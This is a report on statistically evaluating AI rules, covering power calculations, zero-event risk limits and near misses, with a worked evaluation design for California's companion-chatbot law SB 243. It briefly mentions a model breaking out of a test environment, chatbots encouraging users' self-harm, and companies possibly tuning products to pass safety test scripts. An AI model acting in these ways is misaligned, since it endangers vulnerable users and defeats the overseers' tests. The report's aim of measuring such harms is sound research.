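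A safety measure can also lose its value once a rule makes it compulsory. A seat belt protects even a driver who wears it only to avoid a fine, but an audit that an employer buys for that reason may be much less thorough than one from an employer that wants to find faults. Evidence from voluntary audits would therefore not be enough to show that compulsory ones work.

No evidence comparable to the crash evidence exists yet for published frameworks and audits. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on an OpenAI policy blueprint, points out that severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits all rely on methods that nobody has developed. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

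AI laws are also unlikely to work as instruments in the way that belt laws did. Because SB 53's duties began together, an evaluator could not assume that the law affected harm only through the frameworks. The method also divides the estimated fall in harm by the change in conduct, so it is imprecise when a law barely changes conduct. Suppose the estimated fall in harm has a margin of error of 4 percentage points. If the law raised the share of firms with a safeguard by 40 points, the margin is 0.1 points of harm for each point of adoption, but if it raised the share by only 2 points, the margin is 2. A margin of 2 is too wide to be useful, because even a perfect safeguard would reduce harm by about 1% for each additional 1% of firms that adopted it, if the firms were similar.

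Researchers could test the audits of hiring tools by sending matched pairs of test applications to 100 tools and comparing the results with the published impact ratios. If tools with better ratios also treated the pairs more equally, the ratio would be a reasonable measure of bias. The researchers would need to repeat the test a year later to see whether tools whose ratios had improved had also become fairer, because a supplier could raise its ratio just by giving the auditor different data.

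For chatbots, the most useful evidence would come from trials of particular safeguards. A company introducing a fraud warning gradually could give it first to a random half of its users, then compare how much money the two halves lost to fraud. If losses were 20% lower among users with the warning, a regulator could use the number of people who see such a warning as a rough measure of harm prevented. Random audits could show whether auditing leads companies to adopt safeguards that work.

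The results of such trials would go out of date faster than those of crash research, because a warning that works with one model may be useless with a more persuasive one. Researchers would have to repeat the trials for important new models.

Catastrophes are too rare for a trial of this kind, but researchers could measure whether safeguards stop skilled people from misusing a model. They could randomly give testers a model with or without the safeguards and ask them to complete harmless tasks that require skills similar to those used in a cyberattack. If 30% succeeded without the safeguards and 10% with them, the safeguards would have prevented two-thirds of the successes. The trial would not measure how many real attackers would give up or switch to another model.

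## How many incidents an evaluation needs

Even a well-designed evaluation will probably miss a real fall in harm if there are too few incidents. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which still leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the effect.

### Comparing two counts

Suppose an evaluator counts incidents for a year before a rule and a year after it, while exposure and the reporting rate stay the same. If incidents happen independently, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. A count that averages 100 has a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so a drop from 100 to 90 could easily be due to chance.

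If the evaluator expects n incidents before the rule, and the rule prevents a share f of them, the expected drop is fn. The standard deviation of the drop is √(n + (1 − f)n). For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the expected drop must be about 2.8 standard deviations, which gives

n = 7.84 × (2 − f) ÷ f²

An evaluation therefore needs about 47 incidents in the period before the rule to detect a 50% fall, about 350 to detect a 20% fall, and about 1,490 to detect a 10% fall.

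Abraham and colleagues had about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month to work with. At that rate, an evaluator would need six and a half years of data before a rule and the same amount after it to detect a halving of the incident rate. Six months of data on each side would include about seven incidents in total. If there were only five, no result could be significant, because even if all five came before the rule, the p-value would be 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.06.

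### Clusters, trends and bad years

Real incidents tend to cluster, since one faulty update can cause dozens in a week. If the variance of the monthly counts is twice their average, the evaluator needs twice as many incidents. Correlation between months raises the number again. In the Connecticut example, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months meant that 60 months of data gave only as much information as 20 independent months, so the evaluator would need three times as many incidents.

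| Fall to detect | Independent incidents | Variance twice the average | Variance twice the average and months correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 94 | 280 |
| 20% | 350 | 710 | 2,120 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 2,980 | 8,940 |

These figures assume that there was no trend before the rule. If the evaluator also has to estimate a straight-line trend, the number of incidents needed roughly quadruples, because a steady decline and a sudden drop halfway through a series look much alike. Detecting a 20% fall would then take about 1,400 incidents, even if they were independent. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) shows that detecting an effect is even harder if the rule starts well before or after the middle of the series.

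Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, say that studies using interrupted time series rarely include a formal power calculation, which estimates in advance how much data is needed to detect an effect. Many researchers instead use a rule of thumb, such as having 50 to 100 time points, that ignores the size of the effect and how much the data vary. An evaluator could satisfy that rule by splitting a year of data into weeks, but this would not add any incidents.

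Collecting more incidents doesn't always help. Suppose the harm rate varies by about 10% from year to year for reasons unrelated to the rule. Comparing one year with the next could then reliably detect only a fall of about a third or more, even with a million incidents. Detecting a 10% fall would take about 14 years of data before the rule and another 14 after it. A comparison group reduces this problem if its harm rate varies for the same reasons.

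### Planting known effects in real data

In *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018) of RAND, an American research organisation, tested how well the usual methods detect the effects of state laws. They started with real figures for gun deaths in the 50 states from 1979 to 2014, then picked 3, 15 or 35 states at random and gave each an imaginary law with a random start date. In some runs the law had no effect. In others, they raised or lowered the state's deaths by about 3% while the law was in force, a change equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year if every state had the law. They created 5,000 data sets for each combination of settings and checked what each statistical model found.

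For laws that take full effect at once, the table compares an equation like the one Dee used for drink-driving laws with the model that performed best. That model predicts each year's deaths partly from the previous year's and tests whether deaths changed when the law began. A clustering adjustment accounts for correlation between years in the same state.

| | 3 states | 15 states | 35 states |
|---|---|---|---|
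| False positives, standard equation | 52% | 70% | 70% |
| False positives, standard equation with clustering adjustment | 28% | 18% | 16% |
| False positives, best model | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Power, standard equation | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Power, best model | 8% | 27% | 50% |

To compare the models' power fairly, Schell and colleagues first corrected each model so that it gave false positives exactly 5% of the time, as it should. Without this correction, the standard model showed a significant effect in most of the simulated runs where the law did nothing. They estimate that about one in six tests in published research on gun laws would find an effect even if there were none.

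The models had low power because states' death rates rise and fall for many other reasons, not because there were too few deaths. By the Poisson formula, detecting a 3% fall takes about 17,000 deaths in each period. There were about 30,000 gun deaths a year, so each period would need about seven months of national data. The models had 36 years of data and still usually missed the effect.

Significant results from studies with low power also tend to overstate the effect. Freeman's estimate for the 0.08% alcohol limit had a margin of error of about six percentage points, so only an estimated fall in deaths of more than about 6% would have been significant. If the limit reduced deaths by 3%, a study like his would produce a significant estimate about one time in six, and that estimate would be at least twice the true effect. In the RAND simulations, essentially every significant estimate was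 too large.

Some significant results also had the wrong sign, so that a law that saved lives appeared to increase deaths, or the reverse. When three states adopted a law that took five years to have its full effect, 18% of the best model's significant results had the wrong sign, and up to 37% did for other models. With 35 states, fewer than 1% of the best model's significant results had the wrong sign.

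*Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* (Griffin, Schuler and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with opioid deaths from 1999 to 2016 and planted larger effects, of 5%, 15% and 25%. The standard equation gave false positives up to 67% of the time. The linear models had only 4 to 11% power to detect a 5% effect. With a 25% effect in 30 states, the standard equation detected the effect 27% of the time, and a model using the previous year's deaths detected it 73% of the time. When the standard equation gave more weight to larger states, its estimates were biased upwards by more than the 5% effect, so a law that reduced deaths by 5% would on average have appeared to increase them slightly.

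Real evaluations probably have even less power than these simulations suggest. The simulated laws were unrelated to anything else happening in a state, and the researchers knew exactly how quickly each law took effect. The best model also relies on one year's deaths predicting the next year's well, which may not hold for AI incidents. Before an AI rule starts, evaluators could run the same test by reducing the recorded incident counts by a known amount and checking how often their chosen method detects the drop.

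### When nothing has happened

Some AI rules aim to prevent events that have never occurred. If each of n trials carries the same independent risk p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is 5% when np is about 3, so the upper 95% limit on the risk is

p = 3 ÷ n

This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications. For example, a surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above 3%.

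Risk can therefore rise a lot even when no incidents have been recorded. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 3 ÷ 167 = 1.8%, 12 times the old risk.

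*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND calculation that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. That is about a year and a half of driving at the American industry's estimated 2025 mileage. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for showing a 20% improvement on human drivers as 5 billion miles, though it criticises the method as inaccurate when crashes are few.

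An evaluator cannot judge a law against AI catastrophes by counting them over a few years. If none happens in the five years after the law, the upper limit on the rate is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 a year, or three catastrophes every five years. Suppose that there would be one catastrophe every 20 years on average without the law, and that the law halves the risk. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 93% with the law and 86% without it. To detect the halving by comparing counts, an evaluator would need 47 expected catastrophes before the law, which would take 940 years.

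Comparing upper limits doesn't solve the problem. If no catastrophes occur in the three years before a law or the six years after it, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 a year before the law and 0.5 a year after it, but the limit falls only because the second period is longer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare interventions can give incoherent results.

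### Pooling jurisdictions

An evaluator can get more incidents by combining data from several places with similar laws. In the gun simulations, the best model's power rose from 8% with three states to 50% with 35. Schell and colleagues suggest waiting until about 20 states have a law before testing whether its effect is statistically significant.

Pooling should work reasonably well for laws on deepfakes or hiring software, as long as the states define the harm the same way. It adds much less for frontier models, because the three state laws cover largely the same companies. It adds almost nothing for catastrophes, because a catastrophe caused by a model that all three laws cover is still only one event.

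### Near misses

Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, and they are more common than disasters. If developers reported 40 a year, an evaluator could detect a halving of that rate with about 14 months of data from before a rule and another 14 from after it, provided the reports were independent and equally complete throughout.

The argument for counting near misses comes from workplace safety. In 1931, the insurance official Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. People often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate the claim that minor and severe events occur in a triangular ratio from the claim that they have similar causes. An evaluator who uses near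 misses to judge a rule meant to prevent disasters depends on the second claim, because a stable ratio in the past doesn't show that preventing minor accidents will prevent major ones.

Research on American mines gives the safety triangle some support. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year. In an interview about the mining research, reproduced in *The “Safety Triangle”* (2018), the researchers said the triangle's validity depended on how they defined severity.

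*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020), however, found no discernible association between deaths and the total recordable incident rate, which counts injuries per 200,000 hours worked. It used 17 years of data covering trillions of hours of work. Across the United States, the rate fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, but the 5,190 deaths in 2016 were the most in eight years. Growth in the workforce could explain some of the difference, because the deaths are a count rather than a rate.

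Both sets of findings could be correct. A badly run mine may have more injuries of every kind, so its minor injuries give some warning of deaths. A national injury rate includes many cuts and sprains that have little to do with what kills people, and employers can prevent those without reducing the risk of fatal accidents. Even the mining result doesn't show that a rule that reduces minor incidents will save lives, because bad management could cause both the minor incidents and the deaths.

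For AI, an evaluator should therefore count only near misses that could plausibly have led to the disaster in question. A model that breaks out of a test environment, as in the Hugging Face breach, is relevant to loss of control. A chatbot that insults a customer is not. The evaluator also has to consider how dangerous each near miss was:

expected catastrophes = near misses × average chance that one becomes a catastrophe

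Suppose a filter cuts the number of nearly successful attempts to misuse a model from 40 a year to 20, but stops only the clumsy ones. If the remaining 20 are on average twice as dangerous as the original 40, the expected number of catastrophes is unchanged. A new reporting duty could also lead developers to report more near misses, so automatic logs that record the same kinds of event before and after the rule would be better evidence than developers' reports.

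### Stating prior beliefs

Schell and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods when power is low. The evaluator states a range of plausible effects, called a prior, before seeing the data, and then uses the data to update it. The result is a probability for each possible effect instead of a verdict of significant or not significant.

Suppose a study estimates that a rule reduced harm by 20%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. The estimate is not significant. If the uncertainties follow normal curves, three readers would reach these conclusions:

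| Belief before the study | Best estimate after it | Probability that harm fell |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, with a standard deviation of 10 points | 6% fall | 77% |
| 20% fall, with a standard deviation of 10 points | 20% fall | 99% |
| No strong view | 20% fall | 91% |

The readers disagree because the study contains too little information to settle the matter. With a standard error of 5 points, even the first reader would estimate a 16% fall and be almost certain that harm had fallen. Publishing the results under several priors shows how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

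RAND researchers later used this approach on real gun laws. *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020) found the strongest evidence for child-access prevention laws, which concern how people store guns. Ideastream Public Media (2020) reported a 97% probability that these laws were associated with some reduction in gun deaths, however small. In a later analysis of six kinds of gun law, the estimated effects of individual laws were generally small and quite uncertain, according to HealthDay's *Restrictive State Firearm Policies Cut Firearm Mortality* (2024).

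The choice of prior matters most when there have been no events. Winkler and colleagues show that "noninformative" priors, which are meant to have little influence on the estimate, give very different answers in this case. The common ones also put half their weight on risks above 50%, which is absurd for a contrast agent. Winkler and colleagues preferred a prior based on the old agent's risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate of the new agent's risk fell to 0.022%.

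That is a sevenfold fall on very little evidence, since even at the old risk, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions 78% of the time. The estimate fell so far because their prior already put most of its weight on risks very close to zero. A prior with the same average of 0.15%, but weighted as if it came from observing one reaction in 667 patients, gives an estimate of 0.12% from the same data. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole prior, not just its average.

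In the example of one catastrophe every 20 years, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the law halves the risk and a 50% chance that it does nothing. Three years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that the law halves the risk to only 52%. A single catastrophe in those years would lower it to 35%, so even then the law might well be working.

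## A worked design for evaluating one AI rule

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, is easier to evaluate than the laws on frontier models. People talk to chatbots about suicide and self-harm every day, and researchers can test how a chatbot responds without waiting for someone to be harmed. But the law took effect before anyone had collected a baseline, and California has already amended it.

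### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, video-game characters that can't discuss mental health or self-harm, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

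Operators must maintain a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The chatbot must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. These duties cover users of every age. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

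Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period* gives the start date as 1 January 2026. Operators begin reporting annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on 1 July 2027. The law limits each report to the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of the operator's protocols. The state therefore won't learn how many conversations took place, or whether a rise in referrals reflects more use, more distress or better detection.

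An earlier draft would have produced more useful data. Operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot itself brought up the subject, according to a California Legislature analysis. The second figure would have been fairly close to a count of harmful responses. The draft also required regular independent audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law contains neither requirement.

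The amendment, SB 1119, became law on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It keeps SB 243's self-harm protocol but deletes that law's separate duties for known minors (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, chatbots open to children must by default limit each child to one hour per session and two hours a day. If a child seems about to attempt suicide or self-harm, the operator must alert a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

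The deletion has no start date of its own, so it probably takes effect on 1 January 2027, as most California bills do. If so, state law will not require break reminders during the first half of 2027.

The first SB 243 reports are due starting the day the new child-safety duties take effect. They will cover 2026, so no report will cover the year before SB 243 took effect. The next reports will cover 2027, so they will combine six months before the new duties with six months after.

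The governor signed 12 other bills on children's online safety the same day (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One requires social media companies either to stop offering "addictive" features to under-16s or to keep under-16s off their platforms. If California teenagers become safer over the next few years, several laws could be responsible.

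### Self-harm conversations in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues applied their monitoring method to chatbots and self-harm in the two years before SB 243. They looked at conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how many each year included a response that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

Incident databases were little help. The AI Incident Database recorded at least two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries about large numbers of people or chatbots. One of these was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

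Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on OpenAI's own figures. In October 2025, the company said about 0.15% of its users each week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often its models gave undesirable responses in difficult test conversations. From these results, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. They assumed the same percentages held for every chatbot in the United States.

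| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

The paper classifies the trend as "mitigating" because harm grew more slowly than exposure. It gives this classification a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating", allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. Applying those margins directly, with the paper's definition of a flat trend, gives about 82%, 4% and 14% respectively. It is unclear why the published weights differ so much.

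The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. If 12 million is too high, 4 million is too high by the same proportion, and the share stays at 33%. The estimated fall in the harm rate therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results and on whether they apply to other companies' chatbots. Companion services popular with teenagers may respond quite differently. Because the test conversations were difficult, 60% probably overstates how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

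Given these estimates, a simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 could be misleading. The share of harmful responses had already fallen to 8% by October 2025. If no chatbot had changed in 2026, the yearly average would still have fallen from 33% to 8%, and an evaluator could have credited SB 243 with reducing the harm rate by three-quarters. Companies may have made some improvements to prepare for the law, which the governor approved on 13 October, but the largest estimated drop came in August.

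### The claim and the outcomes

A workable protocol would test whether SB 243's self-harm duties led companion chatbots to respond dangerously in a smaller share of self-harm conversations in 2026 than they would have without those duties. A response is dangerous if it encourages self-harm, helps someone carry it out or fails to discourage a stated plan.

The primary outcome would come from scripted test conversations. Clinicians write 200 scripts in which a tester plays a user in distress, and each script is run on every product each month. Some should be very long, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Graders judge the transcripts without knowing which product or month they came from. The researchers keep the scripts secret and gradually replace them so companies can't adjust their products to pass.

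Graders should record crisis referrals separately, because a chatbot could display a hotline number and then go on encouraging the user.

One secondary outcome would be the number of dangerous responses per million real conversations, which researchers would estimate from random samples of operators' logs. This measures what happens to actual users, but it requires the operators' cooperation and strict privacy protections.

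The other would be hospital visits for self-harm, by month, age group and state. These records are closest to the injuries the law is meant to prevent, but chatbots probably contribute to few of the cases. Suppose hospitals treat 20,000 California teenagers for self-harm each year, chatbots contribute to 1% of these cases, and the law prevents half of that 1%. The total would fall by only 100, or 0.5%. Detecting a fall that small would take about 626,000 cases in each period, by the formula for comparing two counts. Evaluators should therefore state in the protocol, in advance, that they will not count an unchanged hospital total against the law. They should still investigate a large rise, since a chatbot that ends every difficult conversation could leave some people with nobody to talk to.

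### Recovering the baseline

Researchers can now test the chatbots of 2025 only if someone saved them. A useful copy includes the instructions and filters around the model, because an operator may have complied with SB 243 by changing only those. Operators that kept complete copies may be more careful than the rest, so results from their chatbots might not hold for the whole market.

The main baseline would be the versions in use at the end of September 2025. An average for the whole year would include the models that OpenAI replaced in August, while a December baseline could already include changes that companies made because the law was coming, so the comparison would miss them. Researchers should repeat the analysis with December versions to see how much the choice of baseline affects the results.

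Researchers could use old conversation logs as a second baseline. Graders would judge a mix of conversations from 2025 and 2026 without being told the dates. Users and companies may have deleted some of the older logs, so the researchers should check whether the remaining ones come mainly from certain products or age groups.

### Comparison products, harms, states and ages

The main comparison group would be exempt products, such as office assistants, that run on the same models as companion chatbots. The researchers should choose products that answer questions outside their intended use, because those that refuse have little room to improve. If a company adds its new safeguards to exempt products too, the comparison will understate the law's effect.

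For another comparison, testers could run scripts on the same companion chatbots in which a user describes dangerous drinking, because SB 243's protocol doesn't cover drug and alcohol use. Eating disorders would be a worse choice, because an operator might reasonably treat them as self-harm. For children, the comparison stops working in July 2027, when Adam's Law will cover drugs and alcohol.

Testers should also run the scripts from California and from a state with no similar law. Comparing hospital visits between them is worthwhile only if the chatbots respond differently in the two states.

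SB 243's self-harm protocol protects both adults and children, so adults can't serve as a comparison group for children. Adam's Law will make an age comparison possible because its new protections apply to users under 18. Researchers could compare people just below 18 with people just above it. But an operator may extend most of the child protections to all its users instead of determining their ages, and researchers then couldn't use its product for this comparison.

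### Fixing the analysis in advance

Changes in reporting can't affect the scripted tests. Graders of real conversations should apply the same criteria to both years and ignore the operators' own flags, which may have become more sensitive. Hospital figures should include all self-harm, whether or not a doctor has linked it to a chatbot. Complaints to the state attorney general would be a poor outcome measure because that reporting channel doesn't have to open until 2028.

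Before grading any transcripts, the researchers would publish the list of covered and exempt products, the grading rules and the formula for the effect. They would use the same formula as for front and rear seats, with exempt products in place of the rear seats. The margin of error has to reflect the number of models tested, because even thousands of conversations with three models can't show how other models behave.

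The researchers would also decide how large an effect has to be to matter. With a threshold of 20%, they could commit to these conclusions:

| 95% interval for the effect on dangerous responses | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Contains only reductions, including some of 20% or more | Evidence for the claim |
| Contains only reductions, all below 20% | Evidence for a small effect |
| Includes no change or contains only increases, and excludes reductions of 20% or more | Evidence against a useful effect |
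| Includes both no change and reductions of 20% or more | Evidence for neither side |

These conclusions are about how chatbots respond to scripts. To conclude that the law also protected users, the researchers would need to find that the share of real self-harm conversations that received a dangerous response fell.

### An invented result

All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Before the law | 2026 | Change |
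|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous responses per 1,000 self-harm scripts, companion chatbots | 300 | 120 | −60% |
| Dangerous responses per 1,000 self-harm scripts, exempt products | 200 | 160 | −20% |
| Dangerous responses per 1,000 drug and alcohol scripts, companion chatbots | 250 | 200 | −20% |
| Dangerous responses per million real conversations, from operators' flags | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Hospital visits for self-harm, California teenagers | 20,000 | 20,400 | +2% |

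The estimated effect on scripted conversations is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 − 1, a 50% reduction. The estimate from the drug and alcohol scripts is the same. A 95% interval from a 30% to a 64% reduction would be evidence for the claim. However, the operators' figures suggest that dangerous responses became more common in real conversations.

Graders then apply the same criteria to samples from both years:

| Real conversations with companion chatbots | Before the law | 2026 |
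|---|---|---|
| Self-harm conversations per million | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| Share with a dangerous response | 10% | 5% |
| Dangerous responses per million conversations | 150 | 110 |

The operators had missed a third of the dangerous responses before the law, so the true rate fell by 27% instead of rising by 10%. It fell less than the scripted tests suggest, partly because more users were discussing self-harm. The tests can't show that increase because testers run the same number of scripts every month.

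The evaluator could conclude that chatbots became safer and that the law probably caused much of the improvement. But if use doubled from 100 million to 200 million conversations, the number of dangerous responses rose from 15,000 to 22,000. If the law halved the danger in real conversations, as it did in the scripts, there would have been 44,000 dangerous responses without it. The small rise in hospital visits doesn't contradict this, because the law's expected effect on that total is too small to detect.

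If the graders instead found that 10% of real self-harm conversations still received a dangerous response in 2026, the evaluator could conclude only that the chatbots did better on the tests, and would have no evidence that users were safer. Companies might have adjusted their products to conversations that resembled the tests, or the test scripts might have missed what real users say.

### Australia's evaluation of its social media age limit

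Australia did collect a baseline before a comparable rule began. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, is evaluating the rule with Stanford University and other academics, and describes the methods in its *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation Methodology Report* (2026). In the weeks before the rule took effect, the evaluators surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each child. Four more surveys follow after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, according to the Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026).

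The plan has several features worth copying. The researchers register their analyses in advance, and the academics may publish their findings without the regulator's approval. Some families also agreed to phone tracking or to let the researchers link their answers to school and health records, so the study relies less on what children say about themselves.

These additional sources are small, though. Of the 3,036 children invited to have their phones tracked, 318 installed the app and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026. Only 283 had completed the permissions for linking health records. The researchers expect about half the sample to drop out at each survey, leaving 450 to 560 pairs by the last one. If unhappy children are more likely to leave, the average wellbeing of those who remain will rise even if nobody feels better.

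The plan's main weakness is the lack of a comparison group, because the rule covers the whole country. The researchers intend to compare children who follow the restrictions with children who don't, but those who follow them may have stricter parents or less interest in social media. eSafety accepts that its evidence will be stronger for the law having contributed to any changes than for the law having caused them. An evaluation of SB 243 would have a better comparison group, since some products are exempt, but a much worse baseline.

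eSafety's first results show why the choice of outcome matters. After three months, the share of under-16s with a social media account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media at all had fallen only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Someone who counted accounts would see a much larger effect than someone who measured use, and neither figure shows whether children were better off. The regulator considers it too early to judge that. The researchers also checked for displacement and found no statistically significant change in the use of AI chatbots, as Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports.

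In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, an independent team (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 436 adolescents before the rule began and 408 of them again about three months after. The team used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cut-off, here the age limit of 16, with people just above it. Someone a month short of 16 should be much like someone a month past it, except that the law covers only the younger one.

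They found no clear difference in social media use at the cut-off. But the averages for wider age groups suggest an effect: daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The sample was too small to settle whether there was one. The researchers had planned it to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use at the cut-off, so a much smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. They also grouped people by their age at the second survey, which would make a real difference harder to see because anyone who had turned 16 in the previous three months counted as outside the law, even though it had applied to them when it began.

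The same problem would arise at 18 under Adam's Law. Researchers should leave out people who recently turned 18, or measure how long each person used the chatbot with the child protections.

### Data to collect before a rule starts

Researchers still have time to collect a proper baseline for Adam's Law, whose main duties start on 1 July 2027. Regulators would need to arrange for the following, ideally covering at least a year before a rule begins:

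- A working copy of each product every month, including its instructions and filters
- Monthly numbers of users and conversations, by age group and state
- Random samples of conversations, with personal details removed, for graders to judge later
- Scripted test results from covered and exempt products
- The date and purpose of every important change to a model or its safeguards
- Monthly hospital records of self-harm, by age, in California and several other states

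Researchers can begin the scripted tests without any data from the companies, and hospitals already keep records. California would need the operators' agreement for most of the rest of the evaluation. Adam's Law requires operators to preserve conversations in which a child shows signs of serious self-harm, but only from 1 July 2027. By then, companies may have deleted the earlier conversations that an evaluator would need for comparison. A legislature could prevent this by requiring companies to keep records starting several months before the safety duties take effect.
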